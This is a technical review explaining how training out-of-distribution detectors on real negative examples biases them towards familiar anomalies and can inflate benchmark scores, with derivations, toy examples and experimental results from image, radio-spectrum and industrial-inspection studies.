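# How training on real negative examples biases out-of-distribution detectors and inflates benchmark scores

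## Out-of-distribution detection, training negatives and the argument in brief

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs unlike a machine-learning model's training data. An image classifier with K known classes can only assign one of those K labels, so it mislabels a photograph of anything else, often with high confidence. To catch such inputs, a detector gives every input an anomaly score, and the system flags the input as foreign when the score passes a threshold. Inputs of the kind the model should handle are called inliers, or in-distribution inputs. The rest are called anomalies, outliers or out-of-distribution inputs.

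Many of the strongest detectors learn from examples of anomalies as well as from inliers. Their developers usually take these examples, called training negatives, from large general-purpose image collections such as ImageNet, COCO or ADE20K. Training on these negatives tends to raise scores on public benchmarks, but the detectors may not do as well on anomalies unlike anything in those collections. A benchmark can test this only if its anomalies differ in kind from the training negatives.

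### Two examples of the task

CIFAR-10 is a standard dataset of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as "truck". A network trained on it outputs ten probabilities that add up to one. The simplest anomaly score is the negative of the largest probability. An image that gets 0.98 for "truck" therefore has a low score, while an image that gets 0.1 for every class has the highest score possible. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, tested this baseline on CIFAR-10 against several sets of foreign images. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the foreign images, the baseline also flagged 34.9% of the genuine CIFAR-10 images on average, too many false alarms for most uses.

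In driving, the model performs semantic segmentation, which assigns each pixel of a camera image to one of K classes. Cityscapes, a common training set for street scenes, has 19 classes, such as road and car, but none for a fallen crate. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) illustrates how a segmentation model confined to its training classes misses unknown obstacles, while an anomaly map, which scores each pixel, marks them. This version of the task is called dense anomaly detection. Its test sets can be very small. RoadAnomaly, which *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) uses, has 60 images with objects outside the 19 Cityscapes classes.

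### Kinds of unknown and kinds of negative

No training set can hold every kind of anomaly. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) formalize this in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*. The network should identify a finite set of classes C, and infinitely many classes lie outside C. Training can sample only a small subset of those, B, whose classes are the known unknowns that the network can learn to reject. Everything outside both C and B is an unknown unknown, and samples of it appear only at test time. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018) make the same division in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, a survey of methods for classifying inputs of known classes while rejecting inputs of unknown ones.

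The meaning of "known unknown" varies between sources. In work on training negatives, the term implies that samples of the unknown are available. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) uses it for something unknown that the model accounts for, such as the possibility of further classes, even if no samples are available.

Known unknowns can appear in the test set too. *LORD* (2023), a study of open-set recognition with such background data, notes that test-time known unknowns correlate with the ones in training and are easier to identify than unknown unknowns. In this report, a test anomaly is "covered" if it resembles the training negatives and "uncovered" otherwise. Resemblance is a matter of degree, so this boundary is less sharp than the one between two classes. For example, a dog breed missing from the negatives is still close to the breeds they contain.

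Negatives also differ in where they come from. In *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) distinguish artificial, auxiliary and true negatives, ranked in that order from least to most informative. Artificial negatives are generated by a procedure. The simplest procedure is to draw random points from the input space, which quickly becomes ineffective as the number of dimensions grows. Auxiliary negatives are public data from the same broad domain, such as pictures from photo-sharing sites or the text of the English Wikipedia, and carry information about what natural images or English sentences generally look like. True negatives are actual anomalies from the application, verified for instance by an expert, and even a few of them improve detection markedly. The real negatives in the argument below are mostly auxiliary. The ranking hints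 at the difficulty with them, because a negative is informative partly because it is close to the anomalies the detector will face, and on a benchmark those are the test anomalies.

### How negatives enter training

Outlier exposure, the method of Hendrycks and colleagues, takes an ordinary classifier f and adds a second term to its training loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\mathrm{in}}}\left[-\log f_y(x)\right] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\mathrm{out}}^{\mathrm{OE}}}\left[H(u; f(x'))\right]$$

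The first term is the usual classification loss, averaged over inliers x with correct class y. It grows as f_y(x), the network's probability for the correct class, falls. The second term is averaged over the training negatives x′. H(u; f(x′)) is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution u over the K classes and the network's prediction, or −(1/K) Σ log f_c(x′), summed over the classes c. It is smallest when every class gets probability 1/K. With ten classes the minimum is log 10, or about 2.30, while a prediction that puts 0.99 on one class and splits the rest evenly gives 6.12. Training therefore pushes the network towards uniform predictions on the negatives, which the anomaly score described above detects. The weight λ balances the two terms. Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text, and classification accuracy barely fell at these values.

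The negatives for the CIFAR-10 classifier came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large scrape of the web, after removal of every image that also appears in the CIFAR datasets. False alarms at the 95% setting fell from 34.9% to 9.5%. The loss constrains the network only on inliers and the training negatives, so its behaviour on any other anomaly depends on how it generalises.

An older and simpler option is to add a "negative" or background class to the network's outputs, train it on the negatives, and use its probability as the anomaly score. Dhamija and colleagues point out that this assumes a network that confidently assigns its training negatives to the extra class will also score that class above all the known ones for every unknown unknown, meaning any input of a kind absent from training. They observe that this is true by construction on most academic datasets such as PASCAL and MS-COCO,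 where researchers often evaluate such systems, but need not hold in the real world, where the variety of things to reject is nearly infinite. They call this a likely source of "negative" dataset bias, an early form of the argument set out below. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation of detectors for plant-disease classifiers, includes an extra class and treats its result as a rough upper bound on what is achievable when the anomalies are known and labelled beforehand.

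Dense detectors also need training images with negatives pasted into them. In *Dense open-set recognition based on training with noisy negative images*, Bevandić, Krešo and colleagues (2021) found that a model trained on whole street images and whole negative images could tell the two apart but could not find a foreign object standing in a street. Its average precision, a measure explained below, was 98.9% on a test that mixed street images with entire images from elsewhere, but 3.5% on street images with animals pasted in. The researchers then took rectangular crops around objects in 544,546 ImageNet images, shrank each crop, by default to 5% of the street image, pasted it at a random spot in a training image, and labelled the pasted pixels as outliers. Training on these images raised average precision on the pasted animals to 34.9%.

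Pasting is only a way to feed negatives to the network, so it can be combined with any of the losses. The 34.9% came from a separate output that estimates the probability of an outlier at each pixel. Training the network to make uniform predictions on negatives, as in outlier exposure, reached 33.8%, and adding an extra class for them reached 25.6%. These figures have margins of five to seven points, so the first two methods are effectively tied.

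### How detectors are scored

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random anomaly gets a higher score than a random inlier. Chance is 50%. FPR95 is the share of inliers wrongly flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the test anomalies, so lower is better. For recall at a fixed false-positive rate, the evaluator instead chooses the share of inliers the detector may wrongly flag, such as 5%, and reports the share of anomalies caught. Ruff and colleagues describe one-class detection in the same terms, as the search for the lowest miss rate (one minus recall) at a chosen false-alarm rate.

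Average precision (AP) is the share of flagged items that are anomalies, known as precision, averaged over recall levels as the threshold moves. Unlike the other three measures, it depends on how common anomalies are. A detector that catches 95% of anomalies and wrongly flags 1% of inliers has a precision of 99% when the two are equally frequent, but about 9% when there is one anomaly for every thousand inliers. Hendrycks and colleagues used one anomaly for every five inliers in all their tests. In road images, the share of anomalous pixels varies between datasets, so if a detector has an AP of 40% on one benchmark and 60% on another, the scores alone do not show that the second is easier.

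### The argument

The case against taking benchmark scores at face value has four premises.

1. A detector trained on real negatives does better on anomalies that resemble those negatives than on anomalies that do not.
2. The anomalies in benchmark test sets often resemble the negatives in common use.
3. A headline score averages over whatever anomalies the test set happens to hold.
4. A system in deployment may meet a different mix, with a smaller share of covered anomalies.

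It follows that the score can overstate how well the detector will perform in use.

Grcić, Bevandić and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection by Robust Learning on Synthetic Negative Data*. They assert the first premise, that training on real negatives produces biased models, which detect related test anomalies better than average. They present the second as a possibility, and the other two are implicit in their description of the resulting evaluation as "over-optimistic". They add that competition on popular benchmarks may gradually lead the field to adapt its training negatives to the test anomalies. This can happen without cheating if researchers try several sources of negatives, publish the one that scores best, and copy each other's choices.

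Delić, Grcić and Šegvić (2023) had made the same complaint more briefly in *Real time dense anomaly detection by learning on synthetic negative data*. Both papers come from the University of Zagreb, where Bevandić and colleagues had developed the method of pasting ImageNet crops, so the criticism applies to the group's own earlier work. The criticism also motivates a rival method, training on synthetic negatives, and no experiment in the 2024 paper isolates the bias.

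Its benchmark table does contain a suggestive comparison. A detector with a separate outlier output, trained on real negatives, has an AP of 96.8% on Fishyscapes Static, which consists of Cityscapes images overlaid with objects from the Pascal VOC photo dataset. Its AP is 31.3% on Fishyscapes LostAndFound, where the anomalies are small real objects lying on the road, such as toys and boxes. The method of Grcić and colleagues, which uses no real negatives, gets 52.1% and 39.4%, so it is worse on Static but better on LostAndFound. Given the first premise, we would expect this reversal if Pascal objects are closer to the negatives than road debris is. The reversal is consistent with the argument but doesn't establish it, because the overlaid objects also differ from the debris in other ways. They are artificially inserted, as pasted training negatives are, and many of them are larger. Bevandić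 and colleagues found their own detector much weaker on small outliers.

The third premise is nearly true by definition. For AUROC, and for recall at a fixed false-positive rate, pooling several kinds of anomaly gives exactly the weighted average of the results for each kind. FPR95 and AP depend on the mix less directly. The fourth premise is the least contested, and outlier exposure rests on something like it. *AP-OOD* (2026) observes that training data fully indicative of later anomalies is hard to find in practice, which is why developers use a large and diverse substitute. Sometimes even a substitute is unavailable. For example, recordings of healthy industrial machines are plentiful, but recordings of defective ones are scarce because defects are rare.

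Recent papers still raise this concern. *GAFD-CC* (Zou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues for detectors that use no auxiliary data, and one reason it gives is that training on such data biases a detector towards the types of anomaly it has seen. *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni, 2026) extends the concern from images to time series. It argues that if negatives and test anomalies came from the same datasets, a model could memorise the signatures of those datasets, and AUROC would be "artificially inflated". Its benchmark therefore takes training negatives and test anomalies from different datasets, as does the three-dataset test of Shafaei and colleagues.

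In the original form of outlier exposure, Hendrycks and colleagues required the negatives and the test anomalies to be disjoint, and deleted shared images to make them so. Lunardi and colleagues also misread this work when they say it permits partial overlap. The requirement guards against testing a detector on images it saw in training. It offers much less protection against resemblance, the subject of the first two premises, because a web-scale collection still holds many images of the same kinds of thing after the shared ones are removed.

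The first premise requires only that detectors perform worse on uncovered anomalies than on covered ones, not that they fail on everything new. Hendrycks and colleagues used natural photographs as training negatives for a classifier of house-number digits, and it could then detect emojis and street-view letters, which look little like those photographs. The benefit of training on negatives can therefore extend to anomalies unlike them. How far a benchmark score misleads depends on the size of the performance gap and on how much the benchmark's mix of anomalies differs from the mix met in use. If a deployed system met mostly covered anomalies, the benchmark could understate its performance.

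## How a detector learns the anomalies it is shown

A detector does better on anomalies that resemble its training negatives because it is trained only to separate inliers from those negatives.

### What the ideal detector computes

Take a detector with a single output d(x), its estimated probability that an input x is a negative and not an inlier. Let p_in(x) and p_neg(x) be the densities of the two sets, meaning how thickly their examples cluster around x. If training draws on both sets equally, the average cross-entropy loss is

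$$L(d) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\int \Big[\,p_{\mathrm{in}}(x)\log\big(1-d(x)\big) + p_{\mathrm{neg}}(x)\log d(x)\Big]\,dx$$

An ideal detector can pick d(x) separately for every x. Setting the derivative to zero at each point gives p_in/(1 − d) = p_neg/d, and therefore

$$d^*(x) = \frac{p_{\mathrm{neg}}(x)}{p_{\mathrm{in}}(x)+p_{\mathrm{neg}}(x)}$$

*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) derives an equivalent formula and points out that it gives the best possible score if the test anomalies come from the same distribution as the negatives. The log-ratio, log p_neg(x) − log p_in(x), is often easier to work with. It rises whenever d* rises, so the two rank inputs identically and have the same AUROC and FPR95.

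The formula depends on where the training negatives lie, and the anomalies met in use may lie elsewhere. Training also enforces the formula only weakly in much of the input space. If the detector outputs d where the ideal is d*, the extra loss at that point is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[p_{\mathrm{in}}(x)+p_{\mathrm{neg}}(x)\big]\;\mathrm{KL}\big(d^*(x)\,\|\,d(x)\big)$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far d is from d*. The factor in front is close to zero wherever inliers and negatives are both rare, so a wrong output there costs almost nothing. Where both densities are exactly zero, d* is 0/0 and has no value at all. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore consider it reasonable to choose negatives whose distribution covers every possible input.

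In regions without training data, the detector's output depends on how the network extrapolates and need not be close to one half, the value that would indicate uncertainty. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, show that a common type of network that computes a piecewise linear function almost always makes confident predictions far from its training data. A detector of this type may therefore classify a strange input as an inlier with high confidence.

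### An example in one dimension

Let the inliers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and let the negatives follow N(4,1). The log-ratio is

$$-\frac{(x-4)^2}{2}+\frac{x^2}{2} = 4x-8$$

This score rises steadily with x. It is −8 for a typical inlier at x = 0, zero at x = 2, and +8 for a typical negative at x = 4. An anomaly at x = −4 is as far from the centre of the inliers as that negative, but it scores −24, lower than the typical inlier. A threshold low enough to catch it would also flag 99.997% of the inliers. The AUROC is 99.8% if the test anomalies follow N(4,1), but 0.2%, far worse than guessing, if they follow N(−4,1).

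The score at −4 is correct for the training task, in which every input is either an inlier or a negative. Inliers are rare at −4, with only about one in 30,000 further to the left, but negatives are about 26 billion times rarer, so an input there is almost certainly an inlier. Giving everything below −4 a 99% probability of being a negative would raise the average loss by only 0.00007, from a total of about 0.06, but no training example rewards doing so.

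A trained detector will not recover the ratio exactly. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) analyses nearly the same case, two normal distributions centred at m and −m, whose true log-ratio is a line of slope 2m. If the distributions are far apart and samples are limited, a classifier can separate the samples perfectly, and its fitted slope then grows without bound. The estimated ratio is then badly wrong, but every rising line still ranks −4 below 0, so a more accurate estimate would not correct this miss.

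Now replace the negatives with a uniform density on the interval from −10 to 10, which is 1/20 everywhere inside it. The log-ratio becomes

$$\log\frac{1}{20}+\frac{x^2}{2}+\frac{1}{2}\log 2\pi \;\approx\; \frac{x^2}{2}-2.08$$

The typical inlier at 0 scores −2.08, while 4 and −4 both score 5.92. A threshold that detects anomalies on both sides now flags only 0.006% of the inliers. But the detector still misses anomalies outside the range of the negatives. At x = 11 the inlier density is tiny but the negative density is zero, so the ideal output is again "inlier".

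### Why developers do not simply use uniform negatives

With uniform negatives, p_neg is constant and the ranking depends only on p_in. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses this fact to show that flagging inputs of low inlier density gives the best possible AUROC if the anomalies are uniformly distributed. Uniform negatives work poorly for images, however, even though they would seem to remove the bias. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and drawing those numbers at random almost never produces anything that looks like a photograph.

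Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a detector to separate CIFAR-10 from uniform noise. Its loss fell almost to zero within a few passes over the data, and it detected noise perfectly, but its AUROC averaged 45.9% over seven other test sets, slightly below chance. *Classification Diffusion Models* (2024) explains that a classifier can separate images from noise very accurately without learning anything meaningful about images.

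In general, classification estimates a density ratio poorly when the two distributions are far apart. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) reports experiments in which the estimates were typically good up to a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 20 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Above that, an exponential increase in the number of samples reduced the error only linearly. The two normal distributions above are 8 nats apart.

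Natural photographs make better negatives because the detector has to learn something about image content to reject them. They still cover only some of the possible anomalies, so the problem at x = −4 returns. They can also differ from the inliers in ways unrelated to content. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that if the negatives were shrunk with a different resizing method, a detector can reach 100% training accuracy from that difference alone and learn nothing useful for other test sets.

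Another response is to keep the incomplete negatives and add an estimate of the inlier density to the score, as *DenseHybrid* (Grcić, Bevandić and Šegvić, 2022) does for road scenes. The paper motivates this with a toy problem in which the discriminating detector fails because its negatives do not cover every cluster of test anomalies. Its score is the log-probability of being a negative minus the log of the estimated density, so an input in a sparse region scores higher even if it resembles no negative. The density term helps only if it outweighs the discriminator's confidence, which it does not do in the one-dimensional example. With the exact densities, the combined score well below x = 2 is about x²/2 + 4x − 7.08. This gives −15.1 for the anomaly at −4 and −7.1 for the typical inlier at 0, so the anomaly still ranks lower.

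### Splitting the score in two

Delić, Grcić and Šegvić (2024), in *Outlier detection by ensembling uncertainty with negative objectness*, accept that training on real negatives biases a detector towards similar anomalies, so they add a second signal to detect others. They take a classifier already trained on the K known classes, add a class for the negatives, and continue training with ordinary cross-entropy. Each training batch holds equal numbers of examples from all K + 1 classes. This gives the network far fewer negatives than methods that use two for every inlier, but Delić et al. still expect the bias to persist.

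Just before its final layer, the network represents an input as a feature vector z. The final layer holds one weight vector w_j per class and turns the products w_jᵀz into probabilities. The first part of the score, negative objectness, is the probability of the extra class:

$$s_{\mathrm{NO}}(z) = P(K{+}1\,|\,z)=\frac{\exp(w_{K+1}^{T}z)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K+1}\exp(w_j^{T}z)}$$

It is high for inputs that resemble the training negatives. The second part, uncertainty, is the negative of the largest probability among the K known classes:

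$$s_{\mathrm{Unc}}(z) = -\max_{k\le K}P(k\,|\,z)$$

It is high when no known class fits well. The final score, called UNO, is the sum of the two.

Suppose there are ten known classes and a truck gets 0.97 for "truck" and 0.01 for the extra class. Its score is −0.97 + 0.01 = −0.96. An anomaly close to the negatives might get 0.95 for the extra class and no more than 0.02 for any known class, so it scores 0.93. An anomaly that resembles neither set might get 1/11 for all eleven classes and score exactly 0. Negative objectness alone would give this last input 0.09, which is close to the truck's 0.01, whereas the sum gives it 0, far above the truck's −0.96. The sum still misses an unfamiliar vehicle that gets 0.97 for "truck".

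The two parts can also be read geometrically. Delić and colleagues note that the weight vectors tend to be at right angles to each other when the network has enough data, capacity and feature dimensions. The extra class then gets a high probability if z makes a small angle with w_{K+1}. Uncertainty depends largely on the length of z, and a short z gives an uncertain prediction whatever its direction. Suppose all eleven weight vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, and z points along the one for "truck". If z has length 8, the probability of "truck" is 99.7%. At length 2 it is 42%, and at length 0 every class gets 1/11.

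For street scenes, the researchers apply the score to a network that divides an image into candidate regions, or masks, and classifies each one. Such a network already has a "no object" class for unused masks. The researchers keep this class separate from the one for negatives because unused masks are also common in ordinary images. A pixel's score is the sum of the mask scores, each weighted by how strongly the pixel belongs to that mask.

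If the two parts respond to different anomalies, they should be only weakly correlated. In the first version of the paper, Delić and colleagues report these correlations between the per-pixel scores:

| Pixels compared | Fishyscapes LostAndFound | Fishyscapes Static | RoadAnomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalies only | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Inliers only | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| All pixels | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.41 |

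The correlation of 0.56 is not weak, but any two working detectors will agree to some extent on data that include both inliers and anomalies. The first row is more relevant. It supports the claim that the two parts detect different anomalous pixels, but it does not show that uncertainty detects the uncovered ones in particular. Combining the parts does help. On RoadAnomaly, with real negatives, their sum has an AP of 88.5%, compared with 80.4% for negative objectness alone and 66.2% for uncertainty alone.

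Whether uncertainty catches the anomalies that the first signal misses depends on how the classifier treats inputs unlike anything in training. Dhamija and colleagues observed that unknown inputs tend to produce short feature vectors and spread-out probabilities, which favours the method. Hein and colleagues' finding counts against it, at least for inputs very far from the training data. Uncertainty can also fail in the one-dimensional example. Suppose the inliers belong to two classes, N(−1,1) and N(1,1). An ideal classifier gives the left class 99.97% at x = −4, compared with 88% at the centre of that class. The anomaly gets a more confident prediction than a typical inlier, so uncertainty also misses it.

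An extra class learned from negative examples is not guaranteed to dominate the known classes, even far from the training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) provides this guarantee, far enough from the training data, by constructing an extra class whose output does not depend on negatives.

### Outlier exposure without an extra class

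Outlier exposure has no output that estimates d* directly, but Bitterwolf and colleagues show that d* enters all the same. Since the loss rewards the correct class on inliers and uniform predictions on negatives, the best prediction at any point x is a mixture of the two, weighted by how common each set is there:

$$P(y\,|\,x) = \big(1-d^*(x)\big)\,P(y\,|\,x,\mathrm{in}) + d^*(x)\,\frac{1}{K}$$

Here P(y|x,in) is an ideal classifier's prediction given that x is an inlier. The loss weight λ multiplies p_neg inside d*, so a larger λ lowers the network's confidence only where negatives occur.

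Write c(x) for the largest probability in P(y|x,in). The ideal anomaly scores of the methods are then closely related:

| Anomaly score | Ideal value | Value where negatives are absent (d* = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate detector, or negative objectness | d* | 0 |
| Uncertainty, with an extra class | −(1 − d*)c | −c |
| Sum of negative objectness and uncertainty | d* − (1 − d*)c | −c |
| Outlier exposure | −(1 − d*)(c − 1/K) − 1/K | −c |

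The anomaly scores in the first three rows differ in detail from outlier exposure, but the last column shows how far the separation argument applies to them. Where there are inliers but no negatives, a pure detector treats every input as an inlier. Outlier exposure falls back on the confidence of an ordinary classifier there, so its negatives don't help but need not do harm. Energy-based detection has no such fallback. It trains a score computed from the network's raw outputs to differ between inliers and negatives, and in the ideal case this score ranks inputs exactly as d* does.

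Detectors that rely on confidence can fail when the inliers are themselves ambiguous. Bitterwolf and colleagues imagine a classifier that identifies which country issued a one-euro coin, with poker chips as negatives. One side of the coin is the same in every country, so the correct prediction for that side is uniform across countries, as it is for a poker chip. Separating the two requires an extra class for the negatives, because outlier exposure cannot do it.

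These formulas describe ideal solutions, and a real network may behave differently, especially where it has seen no data. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested the contrast by training CIFAR-10 models with only photographs of house numbers as negatives. A detector that shared its network with the classifier reached an AUROC of 100% on house numbers, but averaged 58.5% on seven other test sets and got 37.3% on photographs of classrooms. Outlier exposure averaged 88.4% on the same seven sets, close to the average of roughly 85% for a classifier trained without negatives. When the classifier had an extra class for negatives, scoring images by the probability of that class gave an average of 83.6%, and scoring them by uncertainty gave 89.6%.

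With broader negatives, the choice of score mattered much less. Across five combinations of inliers and negatives, an ordinary classifier accepted 60.8% of the anomalies on average, at a threshold that accepted 95% of the inliers. Outlier exposure, the extra class and the shared detector all reduced this to between 18% and 20%. However, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) found that outlier exposure improved a CIFAR-10 classifier on most test sets of unfamiliar classes but not on the handwritten digits of MNIST, probably because the digits differ so much from natural images.

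## Experiments that vary the training anomalies

A direct way to test for specialisation is to change only the training negatives while keeping the network, the inliers and the test set fixed. Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021) did this with six detectors on three datasets in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*. They chose one class of each dataset as the inliers and another as the training negatives, then measured performance on each remaining class separately. Because all the classes come from the same dataset, a detector cannot succeed by detecting differences in resizing or compression.

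### Measuring the change in recall

Their measure, relative scoring bias, is the difference in recall between two detectors at the same false-positive rate. Each detector has a score s and a threshold τ, set so that a share q of the inliers scores below it. In the experiments q is 0.95, which allows 5% false alarms. Writing TPR for recall, the measure is

$$\xi(s,s') = \mathrm{TPR}(s',\tau') - \mathrm{TPR}(s,\tau)$$

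Let s be a detector trained on inliers alone and s′ its counterpart trained with negatives as well. Each detector's bias is how far its recall falls short of the best the model could achieve. The difference ξ is the bias of s minus the bias of s′, so that best value cancels out, and a positive ξ means that the negatives helped.

Let F₀(t) be the share of inliers with a score of at most t under s, and F_a(t) the same share for anomalies. The threshold is then F₀⁻¹(q), and the detector misses a share F_a(F₀⁻¹(q)) of the anomalies. With primes for the second detector, Proposition 1 of the paper states that

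$$\xi(s,s') = F_a\big(F_0^{-1}(q)\big) - F_a'\big(F_0'^{-1}(q)\big)$$

In words, the relative scoring bias is the share of anomalies that the first detector misses minus the share that the second misses.

Under the formula, recall can fall in two ways. Suppose inlier scores follow N(0,1) and anomaly scores follow N(2,1). The threshold is 1.64 and recall is 64%. If training on negatives lowers the average anomaly score to 1, recall falls to 26%. Recall also falls to 32% if the anomaly scores stay the same but the standard deviation of the inlier scores grows to 1.5, because the threshold then rises to 2.47.

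Ye and colleagues also derive how many validation examples are enough to estimate ξ to within ε with probability 1 − δ. If a share α of the examples are anomalies, the number grows in proportion to log(1/δ)/(α²ε²), so rare anomalies make the estimate expensive. The first term of their bound is

$$\frac{8}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{2}{1-\sqrt{1-\delta}}\,\Big(\frac{2-\alpha}{\alpha}\Big)^2$$

For an error of five percentage points with 95% confidence, the bound requires about 5 million examples if 10% are anomalies, and 126,000 if half are. (A second term, for the error in setting the threshold, divides by a constant when it should multiply by it according to the derivation, but this does not affect the growth rate.) The bound is very cautious, since with 7,000 test images in a class, the standard error of a detector's recall at a given threshold is at most 0.6 percentage points. A more serious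 limitation is that the result assumes the validation anomalies are representative of those the detector will encounter. A developer whose only anomalies are the training negatives therefore cannot use it to detect a drop in performance on other kinds.

### Training on one class of anomaly

Two of the six detectors, Deep SVDD and an autoencoder, train on inliers alone. Deep SVDD maps inliers close to a fixed centre and scores an input by its distance from that centre. The autoencoder compresses and reconstructs each input, then scores it by the reconstruction error. The other four detectors add labelled negatives to one of these designs. Deep SAD and the hypersphere classifier build on Deep SVDD, while the supervised autoencoder and the autoencoding binary classifier build on the autoencoder.

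The clearest results come from Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale 28×28-pixel images of clothing in ten classes. Tops were the inliers, and each run with a single negative class used 6,000 tops and 600 images of that class for training. The table gives average recall in per cent, for Deep SVDD in the first column of figures and Deep SAD in the other three. The rows list the classes from most to least similar to shirts, by the pixel distance Ye and colleagues used.

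| Test class | No negatives | Shirts | Sneakers | Half shirts, half sneakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 9 | 71 | 11 | 69 |
| Pullover | 13 | 90 | 13 | 90 |
| Coat | 14 | 92 | 13 | 91 |
| Dress | 17 | 24 | 16 | 23 |
| Bag | 49 | 38 | 80 | 63 |
| Trousers | 32 | 7 | 31 | 5 |
| Boot | 92 | 29 | 100 | 95 |
| Sandal | 30 | 26 | 99 | 92 |
| Sneaker | 55 | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Average of the nine | 35 | 43 | 51 | 70 |

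Shirts look much like tops. Using shirts as negatives greatly improved detection of shirts, pullovers and coats, but recall fell on all five classes from bags downwards, from an average of 52% to 22%. The average over all nine classes still rose, so anyone looking only at that figure would conclude the negatives had helped. The autoencoder-based detectors lost recall on the same five classes, though less on boots, where the supervised autoencoder's recall fell only from 98% to 90%.

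The radio-spectrum data show the same pattern more strongly. The inliers are measurements of normal use of a mobile network, and the anomalies are four kinds of misuse, two narrowband and two wideband. Training Deep SAD on one narrowband anomaly raised recall on it from 3% to 99%, and on the other narrowband anomaly from 2% to 93%. Recall on the two wideband anomalies fell from 99% with Deep SVDD to 38% and 50%.

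In the third dataset, satellite images of land, the inliers were very damp grey soil and the negatives were damp grey soil. Training on the negatives raised Deep SAD's recall from 67% to 92% on red soil but lowered it from 40% to 19% on soil with vegetation stubble. The autoencoders detected almost none of the anomalies in three of the five classes even without negatives, so their results on this dataset are of little use.

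Negatives unlike the inliers did much less harm. With sneakers in place of shirts, Deep SAD improved on all footwear and on bags, and stayed within two points of Deep SVDD on everything else. Deep SVDD's own recall was low, though, and Deep SAD trained on sneakers still missed 87% of pullovers and coats. Some other detectors did get worse; for example, the hypersphere classifier's recall on trousers averaged 11%, compared with 32% without negatives, although it varied widely between runs.

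### Why negatives close to the inliers do more damage

Ye and colleagues suggest that negatives similar to the inliers change the score function more. The supervised autoencoder's loss may explain why. For a negative with reconstruction error e, the loss is 1/e, and its slope has magnitude 1/e². The slope is therefore 100 times as steep at an error of 0.1 as at an error of 1, so training pushes much harder to raise small errors. An autoencoder trained on tops reconstructs most shirts well, so raising their errors requires large changes to the network. Sneakers already have larger errors, so they require smaller changes. Nothing in the loss preserves the features that distinguished boots or trousers from tops during these changes.

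The ideal density ratio alone does not explain this difference. In the earlier one-dimensional example, moving the centre of the negatives from 4 to 1 changes the log-ratio from 4x − 8 to x − 0.5, but both functions rank all inputs in the same order. The damage also depends on how much of the original score remains after training.

### Adding a second class

Training on a mixture of shirts and sneakers reversed most of the losses. Even when sneakers made up 10% of the negatives, Deep SAD's recall on sandals was 84%, compared with 26% for shirts alone, and recall on boots recovered to 87%. Recall on trousers did not recover. It was 6% with that mixture, 5% with equal parts and 10% when sneakers made up 90%. Trousers are not especially close to either negative class, and with equal parts, recall on them fell by 27 points while the average over all classes doubled.

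The mixture illustrates, on a small scale, the argument for training on varied negatives. Adding a class improved detection of anomalies near that class, including some absent from training, but left a gap at trousers, which fell between the two training anomaly classes. A developer would have had no reason to suspect this gap without testing trousers separately.

### Unseen defects in industrial inspection

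Factories face this problem because inspectors can usually collect a few examples of some defects but not of every defect that might occur. *Catching Both Gray and Black Swans* (Ding, Pang and Shen, 2022) calls the task open-set supervised anomaly detection. The detector trains on normal samples and a few labelled anomalies from some classes, and the test set includes anomalies from other classes. On leather, for instance, a colour stain looks very different from a fold or a cut.

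Ding and colleagues argue that detectors trained on labelled defects can be worse at finding unseen defects than detectors trained without any. Their example is DevNet, a network that learns to give labelled anomalies high scores. After training on ten defective samples, DevNet separated unseen tile defects from intact tiles less well than an unsupervised method did. The comparison is a two-dimensional plot of learned features, which does not quantify the difference. To avoid relying on labelled defects alone, their own method, DRA, adds one output trained on artificial defects and another that compares each image with intact reference images.

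Newer tests confirm that unseen defects are hard to detect, but they do not isolate the cause as well as the clothing experiment does. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Set Supervised 3D Anomaly Detection*, scanned real machine parts, such as washers and screws, with five types of defect. They trained detectors on some types and tested them on the rest. With five labelled defects, two adapted versions of DevNet had average AUROCs of 57.2% and 64.5%, and two of DRA had 64.2% and 67.1%. Doubling the number of labelled defects, without adding new types, raised these figures by 0.2 to 6.5 points. On Real3D-AD, another set of scans, all four detectors averaged between 48% and 50%, which is chance. That dataset has only four normal training scans per category and tests on partial views, so the detectors may have failed to learn the task at all, rather than specialised in the training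 defects.

The method that Liang and colleagues propose reached 84.4% with five labelled defects and 82.7% with ten. It stores features of normal parts and of known and simulated defects, and scores each point of a scan as

$$\alpha = (1 - 0.3\,s_A)\,s_N$$

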